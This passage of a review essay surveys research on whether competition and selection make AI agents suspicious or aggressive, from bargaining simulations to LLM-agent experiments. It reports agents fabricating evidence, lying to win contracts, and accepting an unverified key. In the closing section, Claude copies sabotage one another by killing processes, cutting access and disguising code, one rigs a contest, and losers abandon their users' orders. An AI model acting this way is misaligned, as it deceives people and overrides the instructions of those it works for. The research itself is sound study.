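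Uncertainty about the rival's motives also led to caution. The weaker civilisation hid in at most 8% of runs when it knew its rival was reluctant, and in 31% to 50% when it was unsure.

### Suspicion that ends in acceptance

Deeper reasoning can also lead an agent to suspect a trick that nobody is playing. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated a twelve-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

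The simplest sender makes random offers. Another, the haggler, offers less after each acceptance and more after each refusal. A cleverer sender pretends to be random. Refusing a random sender is pointless, so a receiver that believes the offers are random will accept nearly anything. The clever sender opens with a fairly high offer, which the haggler would never do, and then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will accept.

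A shallow receiver is fooled by this. A deep receiver, which has a model of the clever sender, recognises the trick and gets better offers by pretending to be hard to please. But it takes about five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for the shallow receiver. This delay is the clearest case of false suspicion in the simulations. It might be reasonable where clever senders are common, since random-looking offers would then often be a trick.

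The receiver lost most clearly to the haggler, through a different mistake. The haggler opens with an offer close to zero, which the clever sender would not do. The deep receiver has no model of a haggler, so it concludes that the offers are random and accepts most of them. Because the haggler raises its offers only after a refusal, they stay low, and the receiver never learns that it could have bargained. Over twelve rounds, a receiver that refused six offers and then got 0.5 in each of the other six would earn 3 units, while one that accepted 0.1 every time would earn 1.2.

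This is another case of selective feedback, in which a mistake cuts off the evidence that would correct it. The deep receiver misses that evidence because it is too compliant, whereas the agents in the earlier examples missed it because they avoided their counterparts.

Alon and colleagues offer the model as a possible mechanism for paranoia. But the receiver that loses money to the haggler does not retaliate, and it thinks its partner is mindless rather than malicious. When Alon and colleagues made all the non-random agents' choices noisier, the deep receiver mistook a random sender for a harmless but erratic one. Ambiguous behaviour therefore made it suspicious only if it also thought the behaviour was deliberate.

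These errors depend on the agent's rigid assumption that every rival reasons exactly one level below it. Alon and colleagues suggest that a receiver that allowed for a mixture of levels might avoid them, though it would need more computing power. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes a plan to build agents that adjust their depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation. It also mentions that agents might reason too deeply because they mistake a cooperative task for a competitive one. An agent that had met only competitors could easily make that mistake, but no simulation has tested this.

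### An alarm for unfamiliar behaviour

An agent can also protect itself from a cleverer rival without understanding what the rival is doing. In *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) gave the shallow receiver an alarm that compares each sender with the types the receiver knows. The alarm checks how often the sender makes each offer and whether the receiver is earning about as much as it should. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every later offer, although this leaves both sides with nothing.

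The threat worked because the clever sender could predict what would trigger the alarm. It varied its offers and made better ones, and the ratio of its earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The frequency check passes a type if, for every possible offer,

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency,

where δ sets the tolerance. A small δ makes it hard to imitate a random sender, but genuinely random senders then fail the check more often. Suppose there are ten possible offers and a random sender makes each of them 10% of the time. With δ = 1, no offer may appear more than twice in ten rounds. A sender that really is random breaks this rule about 60% of the time. With δ = 2, an offer may appear three times, and only about 13% of random senders fail, but an impostor can repeat its favourite offer more often. Alon and colleagues let δ change with the number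 of rounds for this reason, and warn that a strict setting may harm the receiver when its partner really is random.

The alarm treats a counterpart as hostile because it is unfamiliar. It can go off when the receiver's model of the world is wrong, or even when the receiver is earning more than it expected. Permanent refusal then turns one false alarm into a lasting loss for both sides. Alon and colleagues call it a blunt and often self-destructive instrument. But the designers chose this response, so the simulation does not show that competition would produce it.

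### Learning to attack

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and a training algorithm makes the ones that led to high reward more likely. In self-play, the agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In adversarial training, it practises against another agent that is rewarded for lowering the first agent's score.

The best-known early case of learned aggression comes from a 2017 study of sequential social dilemmas by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind. In these games, agents cooperate or defect through a course of behaviour rather than a single choice. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. Firing itself earned no reward. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire often when apples were scarce.

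Scarcity made the agents more aggressive, but not necessarily more suspicious. An agent has all the apples to itself when its rival is gone, whether or not the rival would ever have fired. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), an undergraduate thesis on learning agents and Hobbes, distinguishes two reasons to defect, fear and greed. Agents defect for both reasons in a prisoner's dilemma, but only out of fear in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is best for everyone but risky for whoever tries it alone. The apple game gives agents a greedy reason to fire, so it cannot show that they fire out of fear.

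Learning agents may end up attacking each other because of how they start, even in a game where only fear can justify an attack. They usually begin by acting more or less at random. In the first-strike game of the last section, attacking is the better choice against a rival that attacks half the time, so two beginners would each learn to attack. Neither would then unlearn it, because an agent that holds back while its rival attacks loses more. They would learn to hold back only if they started out attacking less than one time in nine.

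Neither of these two agents needs to estimate the other's intentions, even though they would look frightened of each other to an observer. Learned attacks of this kind therefore do not show whether an agent has a judgement bias or a low threshold.

### Saboteurs as training partners

Developers train agents against adversaries to expose the agents' weaknesses. This works well in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can fail badly in games where the players need each other. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure in a game where two agents earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour and neither can see where the other is. An adversary can always ruin this game by collecting nothing, because the other agent then earns nothing whatever it does and has nothing to learn from.

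The remedy is to restrict the adversary to behaviour that would be the best reply to some possible partner. It may collect only red coins, because that would be the best choice with a partner who does the same, but it may not refuse to collect any coins, because no partner would make that worthwhile. The adversary can still be difficult to work with, but the other agent can now learn to deal with it.

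Lauffer and colleagues then tested the trained agents against three kinds of attacker. A saboteur may do anything to lower the agent's score. A restrained adversary has the same aim but must follow the rule above. A restrained regret adversary looks for behaviour that another agent could handle well but the tested agent cannot.

| How the agent trained | Score at the end of training | With a saboteur | With a restrained adversary | With a restrained regret adversary |
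|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a saboteur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a restrained adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The agent trained against a saboteur later earned nothing with any partner, including restrained adversaries with which the other agents did well. A simpler explanation than learned distrust is that no action had ever earned it a reward, so it had not learned to play. Training against a restrained adversary gave much better results, though the agent still scored lower in training than one trained through self-play.

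Another method in the same study, adversarial diversity, did produce agents that obstruct strangers. It is meant to create agents with different styles of play, and it rewards an agent for scoring well with copies of itself and badly with the other agents in training. Lauffer and colleagues tried it in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agents scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with the others, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the other cook could not finish a dish. When Lauffer and colleagues added the restriction to best replies, the score with the other agents rose to 240.

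These agents learned aggression towards outsiders because their reward directly encouraged it. They gained from every dish an outsider failed to serve, so blocking a cook could raise their reward even if they had correctly identified it as helpful. A developer who scored a team of agents on its lead over other teams would create a similar incentive.

Lauffer and colleagues tested some of their agents with unfamiliar partners that were willing to cooperate. Agents from the restricted diversity method worked almost perfectly with any partner in one kitchen, while many self-play agents scored close to zero with agents from other methods. The self-play agents had never met an enemy in training. They failed because they had learned one way of dividing the work and could not adjust to another. Poor cooperation with strangers is therefore weak evidence of suspicion unless the experimenter rules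 out unfamiliarity as the cause.

This comparison did not include the agents that trained against a restrained adversary. They would be more informative, because they had reason to expect trouble from a partner.

### Preparing for the worst teammate

Designers of robot teams and similar systems worry that one member may break down or an attacker may take control of it. One early response was minimax training, which teaches an agent to do as well as possible against the worst that others could do. M3DDPG, a 2019 algorithm, applies this to groups by training each agent as though all the others might change their actions slightly to work against it.

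*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls preparing for the worst case overly conservative, since an attacker is unlikely to control every teammate. Suppose an agent earns 4 by working with a loyal teammate, loses 10 by working with a traitor, and earns 1 by working alone. If 1% of teammates are traitors, cooperating earns 3.86 on average. An agent that prepares for the worst works alone and earns 1, and it would do the same if only one teammate in a million were a traitor. Its alarm threshold is effectively zero, and it behaves exactly as it would if it firmly believed that every teammate was a traitor.

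Later methods accounted for how common traitors are but used one compromise policy for all teammates. In the same example, if 30% are traitors, cooperating with everyone loses 0.2 on average, so the best fixed policy is again to work alone and earn 1. An agent that could first find out who was loyal would earn 4 in 70% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 3.1 on average.

Li and colleagues built agents that try to identify a traitor among their teammates. Each agent has a separate network that estimates which teammate is the traitor from what the agent has seen so far, and the agent uses this estimate to choose its actions. The researchers trained the network by comparing its estimates with the truth. They tested the agents in a simple matrix game, a foraging task and a small battle in the video game *StarCraft II*, with at most one traitor at a time.

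These agents came close to the highest reward still possible in each game when the team included a traitor. When all their teammates were loyal, they did about as well as agents from a standard method that has no protection against traitors. This is one of the few cases where researchers trained agents against hostile partners and then tested them with peaceful ones. The agents showed no sign of lasting suspicion. The result fits the idea that training an estimate for accuracy protects an agent from judgement bias, although team scores do not measure the estimates directly.

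*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) limits the hostility in training instead. One component selects which teammate fails and when, favouring moments when the failure matters most, and another controls what the faulty teammate does. The method raised final performance by up to 116.7% in a *StarCraft* benchmark and 44.6% in a foraging task. Because faults occur only at certain moments, the agents also practise with working teammates, which a purely worst-case method would not allow.

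These robust agents mostly take precautions, such as working alone or keeping their distance. These precautions do their teammates little direct harm, though they may leave them without help. Such worst-case training is therefore better evidence for a low alarm threshold than for attacks.

### Games with a hidden enemy

In social-deduction games, most players belong to one team but do not know which of the others are secretly working against them. In *Among Us*, crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while impostors try to kill them. After someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. These games are more relevant to threat detection than the others in this section, because crewmates must judge players whose intentions are unclear and act on that judgement.

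Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play a simplified version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor, in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When they rewarded it mainly for winning, it played better overall but could not identify the impostor. Even a model that could identify impostors at first soon lost the ability and voted for every player with equal probability. At the first vote, with one crewmate dead, a crewmate voting this way would accuse an innocent player about two times in three.

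The reward for winning was too weak a signal to teach good judgement, because a crewmate could vote correctly and lose, or accuse an innocent player and win because the others voted correctly. Selection for winning therefore led to many false accusations because the agents had stopped telling players apart, not because it favoured suspicion.

Sarkar and colleagues then added a training signal for predicting the impostor correctly, and another that rewarded a crewmate when its message raised the others' belief in the true impostor's guilt. Together these doubled the win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The crewmates also made up evidence. A crewmate that suspected the right player would say whatever was most likely to persuade the others, because it was rewarded for changing their beliefs whether or not its message was true.

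In some training runs, the crewmates learned to win more easily by all staying silent during discussions and voting out whoever spoke, or by all waiting in the starting room and voting out whoever left it. This worked almost perfectly at first, because only the impostor did not know the convention. The crewmates would also have ejected an innocent newcomer for talking, since it would not have known the convention either. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate fixed during training, so that the others had to work with a teammate that did not share their habits.

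Of these studies, this one comes closest to selection for hostility towards unfamiliar agents. The crewmates attacked a player, in the sense of removing it from the game, because it behaved differently. Their belief that the player who spoke was the impostor was accurate in training, where only the impostor spoke. It would have become false only when they met someone new.

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured accusations more directly. Language models played a similar game with five crewmates and two impostors. The players could not talk, so they had to judge each other by behaviour alone, and they could decline to vote. When crewmates did vote, they picked an impostor 29.9% of the time on average, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Most models did about equally badly regardless of size, but all of those tested were open models from 2025 or earlier, so newer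 ones may do better.

A false-accusation rate of 70% does not by itself show a judgement bias. The game gives 3 points for identifying an impostor and deducts 2 for wrongly ejecting a crewmate. On those scores alone, a vote is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds 40%, and a player who can only guess should abstain. The crewmates voted anyway, perhaps because they overestimated how much they knew, or because they thought leaving an impostor in the game was worse than the score for a single vote suggests. They had some reason to think the latter, since a crewmate loses 6 points when an impostor kills it and 10 when its team loses.

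Shindo and colleagues also asked each player how much it trusted every other player, which separates belief from voting. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, but the score does not show whether a player is too suspicious or too trusting. Suppose two of a crewmate's six counterparts are impostors. A crewmate that gives each of the six a one in three chance of being an impostor scores 0.222. One that is too suspicious and says one half scores 0.25, the same as one that is too trusting and says one sixth. Comparing the average stated suspicion with the true share of impostors would distinguish the two.

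Even a well-calibrated player could become biased by moving to a different setting. In the games of Sarkar and colleagues, one in four of a crewmate's counterparts was an impostor, so an agent that learned this base rate would have accurate beliefs in training. Suppose it then worked on the shared server from the earlier example, where 2% of agents are hostile and missing files are three times as likely if a counterpart is hostile. If it kept its old base rate and found files missing, it would put the probability of sabotage at 50%, when the right figure is 5.8%. The same could happen to a commercial model that trains mostly against simulated attackers.

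Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of crewmates, the layout of the ship and the number of tasks, but every game had one impostor, and the crewmates had to vote for somebody at each meeting. The crewmates therefore had no chance to learn when suspicion is unnecessary. A game with no impostor would be a simple test of whether they suspect each other anyway.

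## Language-model agents put under selection

Training changed the crewmates in *Among Us* by adjusting their parameters. Experimenters can also put language-model agents under selection without changing the model's parameters. They copy the agents that earn the most, remove those that run out of resources, or let each agent rewrite its own instructions after seeing its results. Most of these experiments recorded cooperation, attacks or lies, but few recorded what the agents believed about each other.

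### Copying the winners

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let the strategies compete in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size, here twelve agents. At each step, the process copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. This repeats until one type holds all twelve places. If payoffs made no difference, a type that started with four places would take over in a third of runs, so selection is working against any such type that takes over less often.

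The study repeats the protocol of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) with newer models. For each of three prompt styles, every model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which a model from the same company turned into programs. Each agent in the population had one of these three attitudes rather than a fixed strategy. For each 1,000-round match, it drew one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random, so copying an agent passed on its attitude but never produced a new strategy.

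In an evenly mixed population using the strategies Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the plainest prompt, aggressive agents average 1.64 points a round and cooperative agents average 2.59. A cooperative agent is therefore about 1.6 times as likely to leave a copy. Aggressive agents took over in 2% of 500 runs.

Cooperative agents took over more often than either other type in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the remaining two, neutral agents were narrowly ahead. Aggressive agents did worse than chance in all twelve, even when they started with eight of the twelve places:

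| Aggressive agents at the start | Takeovers expected by chance | Takeovers without noise | Takeovers with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2% to 27% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12% to 65% | 52% to 77% |

When noise was added, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. This helped the aggressive agents in every combination, probably because accidental defections started feuds that more generous strategies would have ended sooner. With noise, aggressive agents that started as a majority did better than chance in three combinations, all using strategies from Google's Gemini models.

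Zúñiga Bolívar calls the overall pattern a cooperative bias, but the neutral programs also almost always cooperated with peaceful opponents. Once the aggressive agents had gone, cooperative and neutral agents earned nearly the same, and chance largely decided which of them took over. The cooperative programs behaved much like Retaliator in the animal contests, starting peacefully and hitting back when attacked. Claude's cooperative programs cooperated with aggressive opponents only 30% of the time.

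The rules of the game strongly favor cooperating first. A program that cooperates first against a constant defector loses one point in the opening round and can defect from then on. A program that always defects against a willing partner, and so provokes permanent retaliation, scores 1,004 points instead of 3,000. Defecting from the start would make sense only if the chance of meeting a constant defector were above 99.95%. The result is good evidence that selection works against unprovoked attack, but only when the first attack does almost no harm and the players interact for many rounds.

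One prompt style asked a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies. With this prompt, Claude's aggressive agents took over in 23% of runs from an even start, up from 2%, and in 59% of runs where they started as the majority, up from 12%. They seem to have succeeded largely by becoming less aggressive. When two of the rewritten aggressive programs met, they averaged 2.43 points a round, much closer to the 3 for mutual cooperation than to the 1 for mutual defection. Zúñiga Bolívar, however, reads the result partly as a warning that careful reasoning makes aggression more effective.

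### Anonymous groups

Retaliation works in a two-player game because an agent knows who defected. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied group games without that knowledge. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant built on one of three models and told to be either selfish or collectively minded. The assistants could see how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones. Each user then compared results with a random peer, and was more likely to copy that peer's model and attitude the further ahead the peer was.

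In larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish and poor. In one of the games, the reason is that contributors get back less as the group grows. Each contribution to a common fund doubles and is then shared equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. An agent that withholds its contribution to punish a free-rider also hurts the other 62 members, who may then withhold theirs. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the copying rule explains the contrast with the Moran result. The two studies also used different games, so they do not contradict each other.

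Neither study shows that suspicion spread, because selfish assistants could earn more without expecting harm from anyone. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), an earlier experiment, also found that results depended heavily on the model. The better-scoring half of its agents survived each generation and gave advice to newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no comparison run without selection, so some of these changes could have come from the models' habits when writing new strategies.

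### An agent that attacked its own type

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated hunter-gatherer agents that could collect plants, hunt, share health points, have children, and rob, fight and kill each other. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who shared their concern for others, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents about themselves. Children inherited their parent's type unchanged.

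In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed in the first step that the others should eliminate the two selfish agents. In the second step, one selfish agent concluded that the other had to be eliminated first, calling it "same type, most dangerous". It attacked immediately and kept attacking, but the victim never hit back and spent its turns trying to join hunts. A kin-focused agent killed the weakened victim in step 10, and the coalition had killed the attacker by step 15.

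Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that selfish agents destroy themselves because they have no concept of a teammate. The attacker was at least wrong about the immediate danger, since its victim did not attack. But the coalition also chose its two targets before either had harmed anyone, because every agent in this run could see the others' types. Both campaigns were therefore pre-emptive, and only the group's succeeded, so the run is better evidence for having allies than for showing restraint.

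It is also only one run. The aggregate results count how often at least one member of a type was alive after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs and universal agents in 12. These counts support the claim that selfishness did badly under these rules, but they do not show how often selfish agents attacked their own type or whether that was why they died out. The kin-focused type, which made the fatal attack in the case above, died out in all four runs with scarce food.

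The runs with hidden types are more relevant to ambiguous counterparts. Zhou and colleagues report that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost useful partners, whereas universal agents avoided this error by helping everyone. False alarms could plausibly do harm in this way, but the survival counts barely support that explanation. Reciprocal agents survived in two of eight runs when types were visible and in two of four when they were hidden, so hiding the types did not noticeably hurt them.

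### Trade and attack under pressure

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) also has scarcity as its main variable. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid, gathered food, traded and fought. Each used up a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and died when it had none left.

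| Upkeep per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

Trade peaked at medium pressure, but much of the drop at the highest upkeep occurred because the game was shorter. Agents completed 0.48 trades per turn at an upkeep of 5 and 0.40 at 7. Attacks fell mainly because fewer agents were left alive to make them. Most upkeep levels had only one run, so the peak in trade could be due to chance.

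In a variant with low upkeep, agents needed a willing partner to reproduce, and no agent attacked another in 40 turns. This is consistent with the idea that valuable partners raise the threshold for attack. But Pasichnyk also changed the grid size and other rules, and ran this variant only once.

The experiment shows only how one model reacts to pressure. The deaths in the arena did not select for any strategy, because each game began with fresh agents on the same model and nothing that survivors had learned carried over. Even in the reproductive variant, offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, not instructions.

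### Agents that learned to win by lying

Self-modifying agents can pass on what they have learned. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in 50 bidding scenarios. Two agents compete for a contract, each with a private profile of its true abilities. In one scenario, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say, while an auditor compares their statements with their profiles.

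After a five-round session, the agent reviewed the result and rewrote its own instructions. Under neutral guidance, it was free to change them however it wanted. In other versions, the researchers urged it to win honestly or encouraged it to deceive. The agent rewrote its instructions only once, so the experiment measures only the first step of a longer evolution.

The neutral version covered all six models. Where the instructions did not mention deception, the results averaged as follows:

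| Measure | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Wins increased greatly, but lying increased only slightly because nearly every agent was already lying at the start. Ying and colleagues attribute the wins to more skilful deception, but agents may also have learned to address the client's requirements more directly. It is also strange that the two bidders together won only about 8% of contests before the rewrite, although the client was instructed to name a winner. Part of the improvement may come from whatever made the client reject both bidders.

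Agents guided towards honesty could also win. In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Gemini won every contest after honesty-guided rewriting, while Kimi won 90% after deception-guided rewriting. The agents guided towards honesty still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session under this guidance, compared with fewer than four under neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as extra rhetorical effort, yet they define the measure as a count of false claims.

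Ying and colleagues argue that deception is strong mainly because it transfers to new scenarios. When agents took strategies learned in one scenario into nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won all nine with deceptive strategies. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%, or six of nine. The experiment has no population of liars for a few honest agents to invade, so it does not test the claim by Ying and colleagues that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

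### Why more lying need not breed suspicion

A drift towards deception would make suspicion more valuable to those who deal with the deceivers. Suppose a buyer loses 10 units by hiring a bidder that cannot deliver and spends 1 unit on checking a bid. Checking is worthwhile when more than 10% of bids are false. If lying spread from 5% to 20% of bids, checking would start to save buyers money, and selection could favour more suspicious buyers.

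The bidding experiment does not demonstrate this second step. False claims appeared in 88% of sessions before the rewrite, so such a buyer should already have checked every bid, and an increase to 94% would not change that. The client also never discovered who had lied, suffered no loss from a bad choice and never rewrote its own instructions, so selection could not act on how suspicious it was.

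Doubting a statement also differs from expecting an attack. A bidder that lies about its deadline does so to win the contract, not to damage the buyer's systems. The useful response is to ask for evidence, and a buyer that learned to do so would become more cautious but not more hostile.

The experiments differ in what agents could inherit, and none of them compared the agents' estimates of hostility with the truth:

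| Experiment | What varied | What carried over | What counted as success | Closest measure of suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude | The attitude | Payoff in two-player games | Cooperation with each type of opponent |
| Willis and colleagues | Model and attitude | The pair a user copied | Payoff in group games | Cooperation rates |
| Zhou and colleagues | Moral type | The parent's type | Survival and reproduction | Agents' notes about each other |
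| Pasichnyk | Upkeep | Nothing between games | Survival | Number of attacks |
| Ying and colleagues | Guidance for self-reflection | Rewritten instructions | Winning the contract | None |

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method that might let experimenters study agents' beliefs more directly. The study ran evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments and recorded the agents' written reasons for their moves. It coded a sample of more than 5,000 reasons by hand, partly for whether the agent was reasoning about its opponent. Coders could also mark when an agent expected betrayal and compare each expectation with the opponent's next move. Over enough moves, this would distinguish agents that overestimate hostility from agents that defect for gain.

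### One bad encounter, many copies

Suspicion spreads through an animal population when suspicious animals outlive others and have offspring. A self-modifying agent can instead write a lesson into its instructions after one bad encounter, and if other agents share those instructions, they all change at once.

Suppose 100 copies of an agent share one set of instructions, and each copy meets one counterpart a day. If 2% of counterparts are hostile, each copy has a 2% chance of meeting a hostile one on the first day, but the chance that at least one copy does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If any copy that is attacked can add "assume that other agents are hostile" to the shared instructions, all 100 copies will probably be following that rule by the end of the day, although on average 98 of them will have met only peaceful counterparts.

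The mistake is in the lesson the copies share. If they pooled all their encounters, they could estimate the base rate of hostility far better than any one of them could alone. But an agent that reflects only after losses records two attacks and leaves out 98 uneventful meetings. Selective feedback can then keep the rule in place, and the agents may even treat the absence of further attacks as proof that it works.

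A warning about hostile strangers could also spread by accident. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every token, the whole final population descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs, compared with none of the 10 runs where agents were removed at random. If the founder's prompt had contained such a warning, it could have spread along with the instructions to be brief, though it might also have disappeared when the model reworded the prompt for each new agent.

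An agent will not necessarily follow a written rule. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered the stored experience of self-evolving agents to test what they used. The agents relied on raw records of past episodes but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons. A full transcript of an attack might therefore make an agent more suspicious than a one-line warning would, and researchers who inspect only the agent's written rules could miss that effect.

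### Trust rules in memory and code

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct record of agents writing rules about trust. Six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with persistent memories and instruction files that they could rewrite. One accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to keep a trust level for each contact and to verify results instead of accepting claims. When one agent exposed a fraudulent freelance marketplace, the group flagged the marketplace so that the others would not have to discover the fraud themselves.

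These were specific precautions. A separate trust level for each contact lets an agent distrust a swindler without distrusting every stranger. Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation, though humans monitored the agents and could stop any of them. The method for updating the agents' policies also required a pattern to recur across several episodes, which should reduce the influence of a single bad encounter.

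*OpenLife* did not test whether distrust helped agents survive. The researchers planned for each agent to live on a fixed budget and its earnings, but none earned enough, so they gave the agents a daily allowance. They also rewrote the system prompt during the run and had no control group. The observations show that language-model agents can invent and share rules about trust, and such rules are a source of the variation that selection would need.

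Longer memory may make agents less trusting. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see in repeated games. Some models cooperated steadily regardless of the number, but others cooperated most when they saw no more than about five rounds and less as the record grew, apparently because old betrayals slowed the recovery of trust. The study did not apply selection, but agents selected for longer memory, perhaps because it helps with their other tasks, could become less forgiving as a side effect.

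Some designs test a lesson before storing it. The method in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) accepts a lesson only after checking that it helps on other tasks, searching for cases where it fails, and confirming that it does not make the agent worse at tasks it could already do. This requires a reliable way to check results. A programming task may come with tests, but an agent that has just lost its files often cannot verify whether its counterpart meant to delete them.

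*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test for suspicion. A second agent scores a customer-service agent's answers, the scores go into the service agent's memory, and a judge later checks whether its behaviour has become inappropriate. An experimenter could instead fill the memory with disputes between agents, then introduce a peaceful agent and see whether the first one makes a backup, asks a question or attacks.

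Rules written as code are easier to track than rules in a memory file. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had pairs of agents submit programs that could read each other's source code. Over ten rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and results, then rewrote its own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

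The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation. Only the deceptive agents used feints, and they did not outscore their opponents by much. Defensive code therefore did not indicate hostile intent in these games. An agent that treated every countermeasure as a threat would have wrongly flagged some of its most cooperative counterparts.

Reading a counterpart's source code reduces uncertainty about how it will behave but does not eliminate it. In a separate test on 239 human-written strategies, the best model correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random. An agent that must judge a counterpart from its code would therefore still raise some false alarms and miss some threats.

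Code can also separate an agent's belief about hostility from its threshold for acting on that belief, which prompts rarely do. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolved strategies for a capture-the-flag game by having a language model rewrite them, and one of the rewriting prompts told the model to change only constants, thresholds and other parameters. If a program first estimated the probability of hostility and then compared it with a fixed number, a researcher could see which of the two each rewrite changed. Capture the flag is unsuitable for this test because every opponent is an enemy.

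## How current language models treat ambiguous counterparts

Researchers have also tested how trained language models treat counterparts whose intentions are unclear. These experiments can show how suspicious current models are to start with and how much they differ from one another, which are the differences that selection would have to act on. The experiments themselves applied no selection, because nobody copied, dropped or retrained a model according to its results, so they cannot show that competition makes agents suspicious.

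### Three agents with incompatible orders

The example of a server on which agents keep undoing each other's work comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own simulated computer. Anthropic told all three to rewrite the same web service on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

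Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them while protecting its own work. Agents shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own code. The sabotage became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

The models differed most in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution, and as settled by force if one locked the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, and some runs never settled. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were usually over within two hours.

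In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. A run that ended in a truce was therefore not necessarily peaceful throughout. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

Many truces began when the agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders. They removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. The losers conceded and abandoned their own users' orders.

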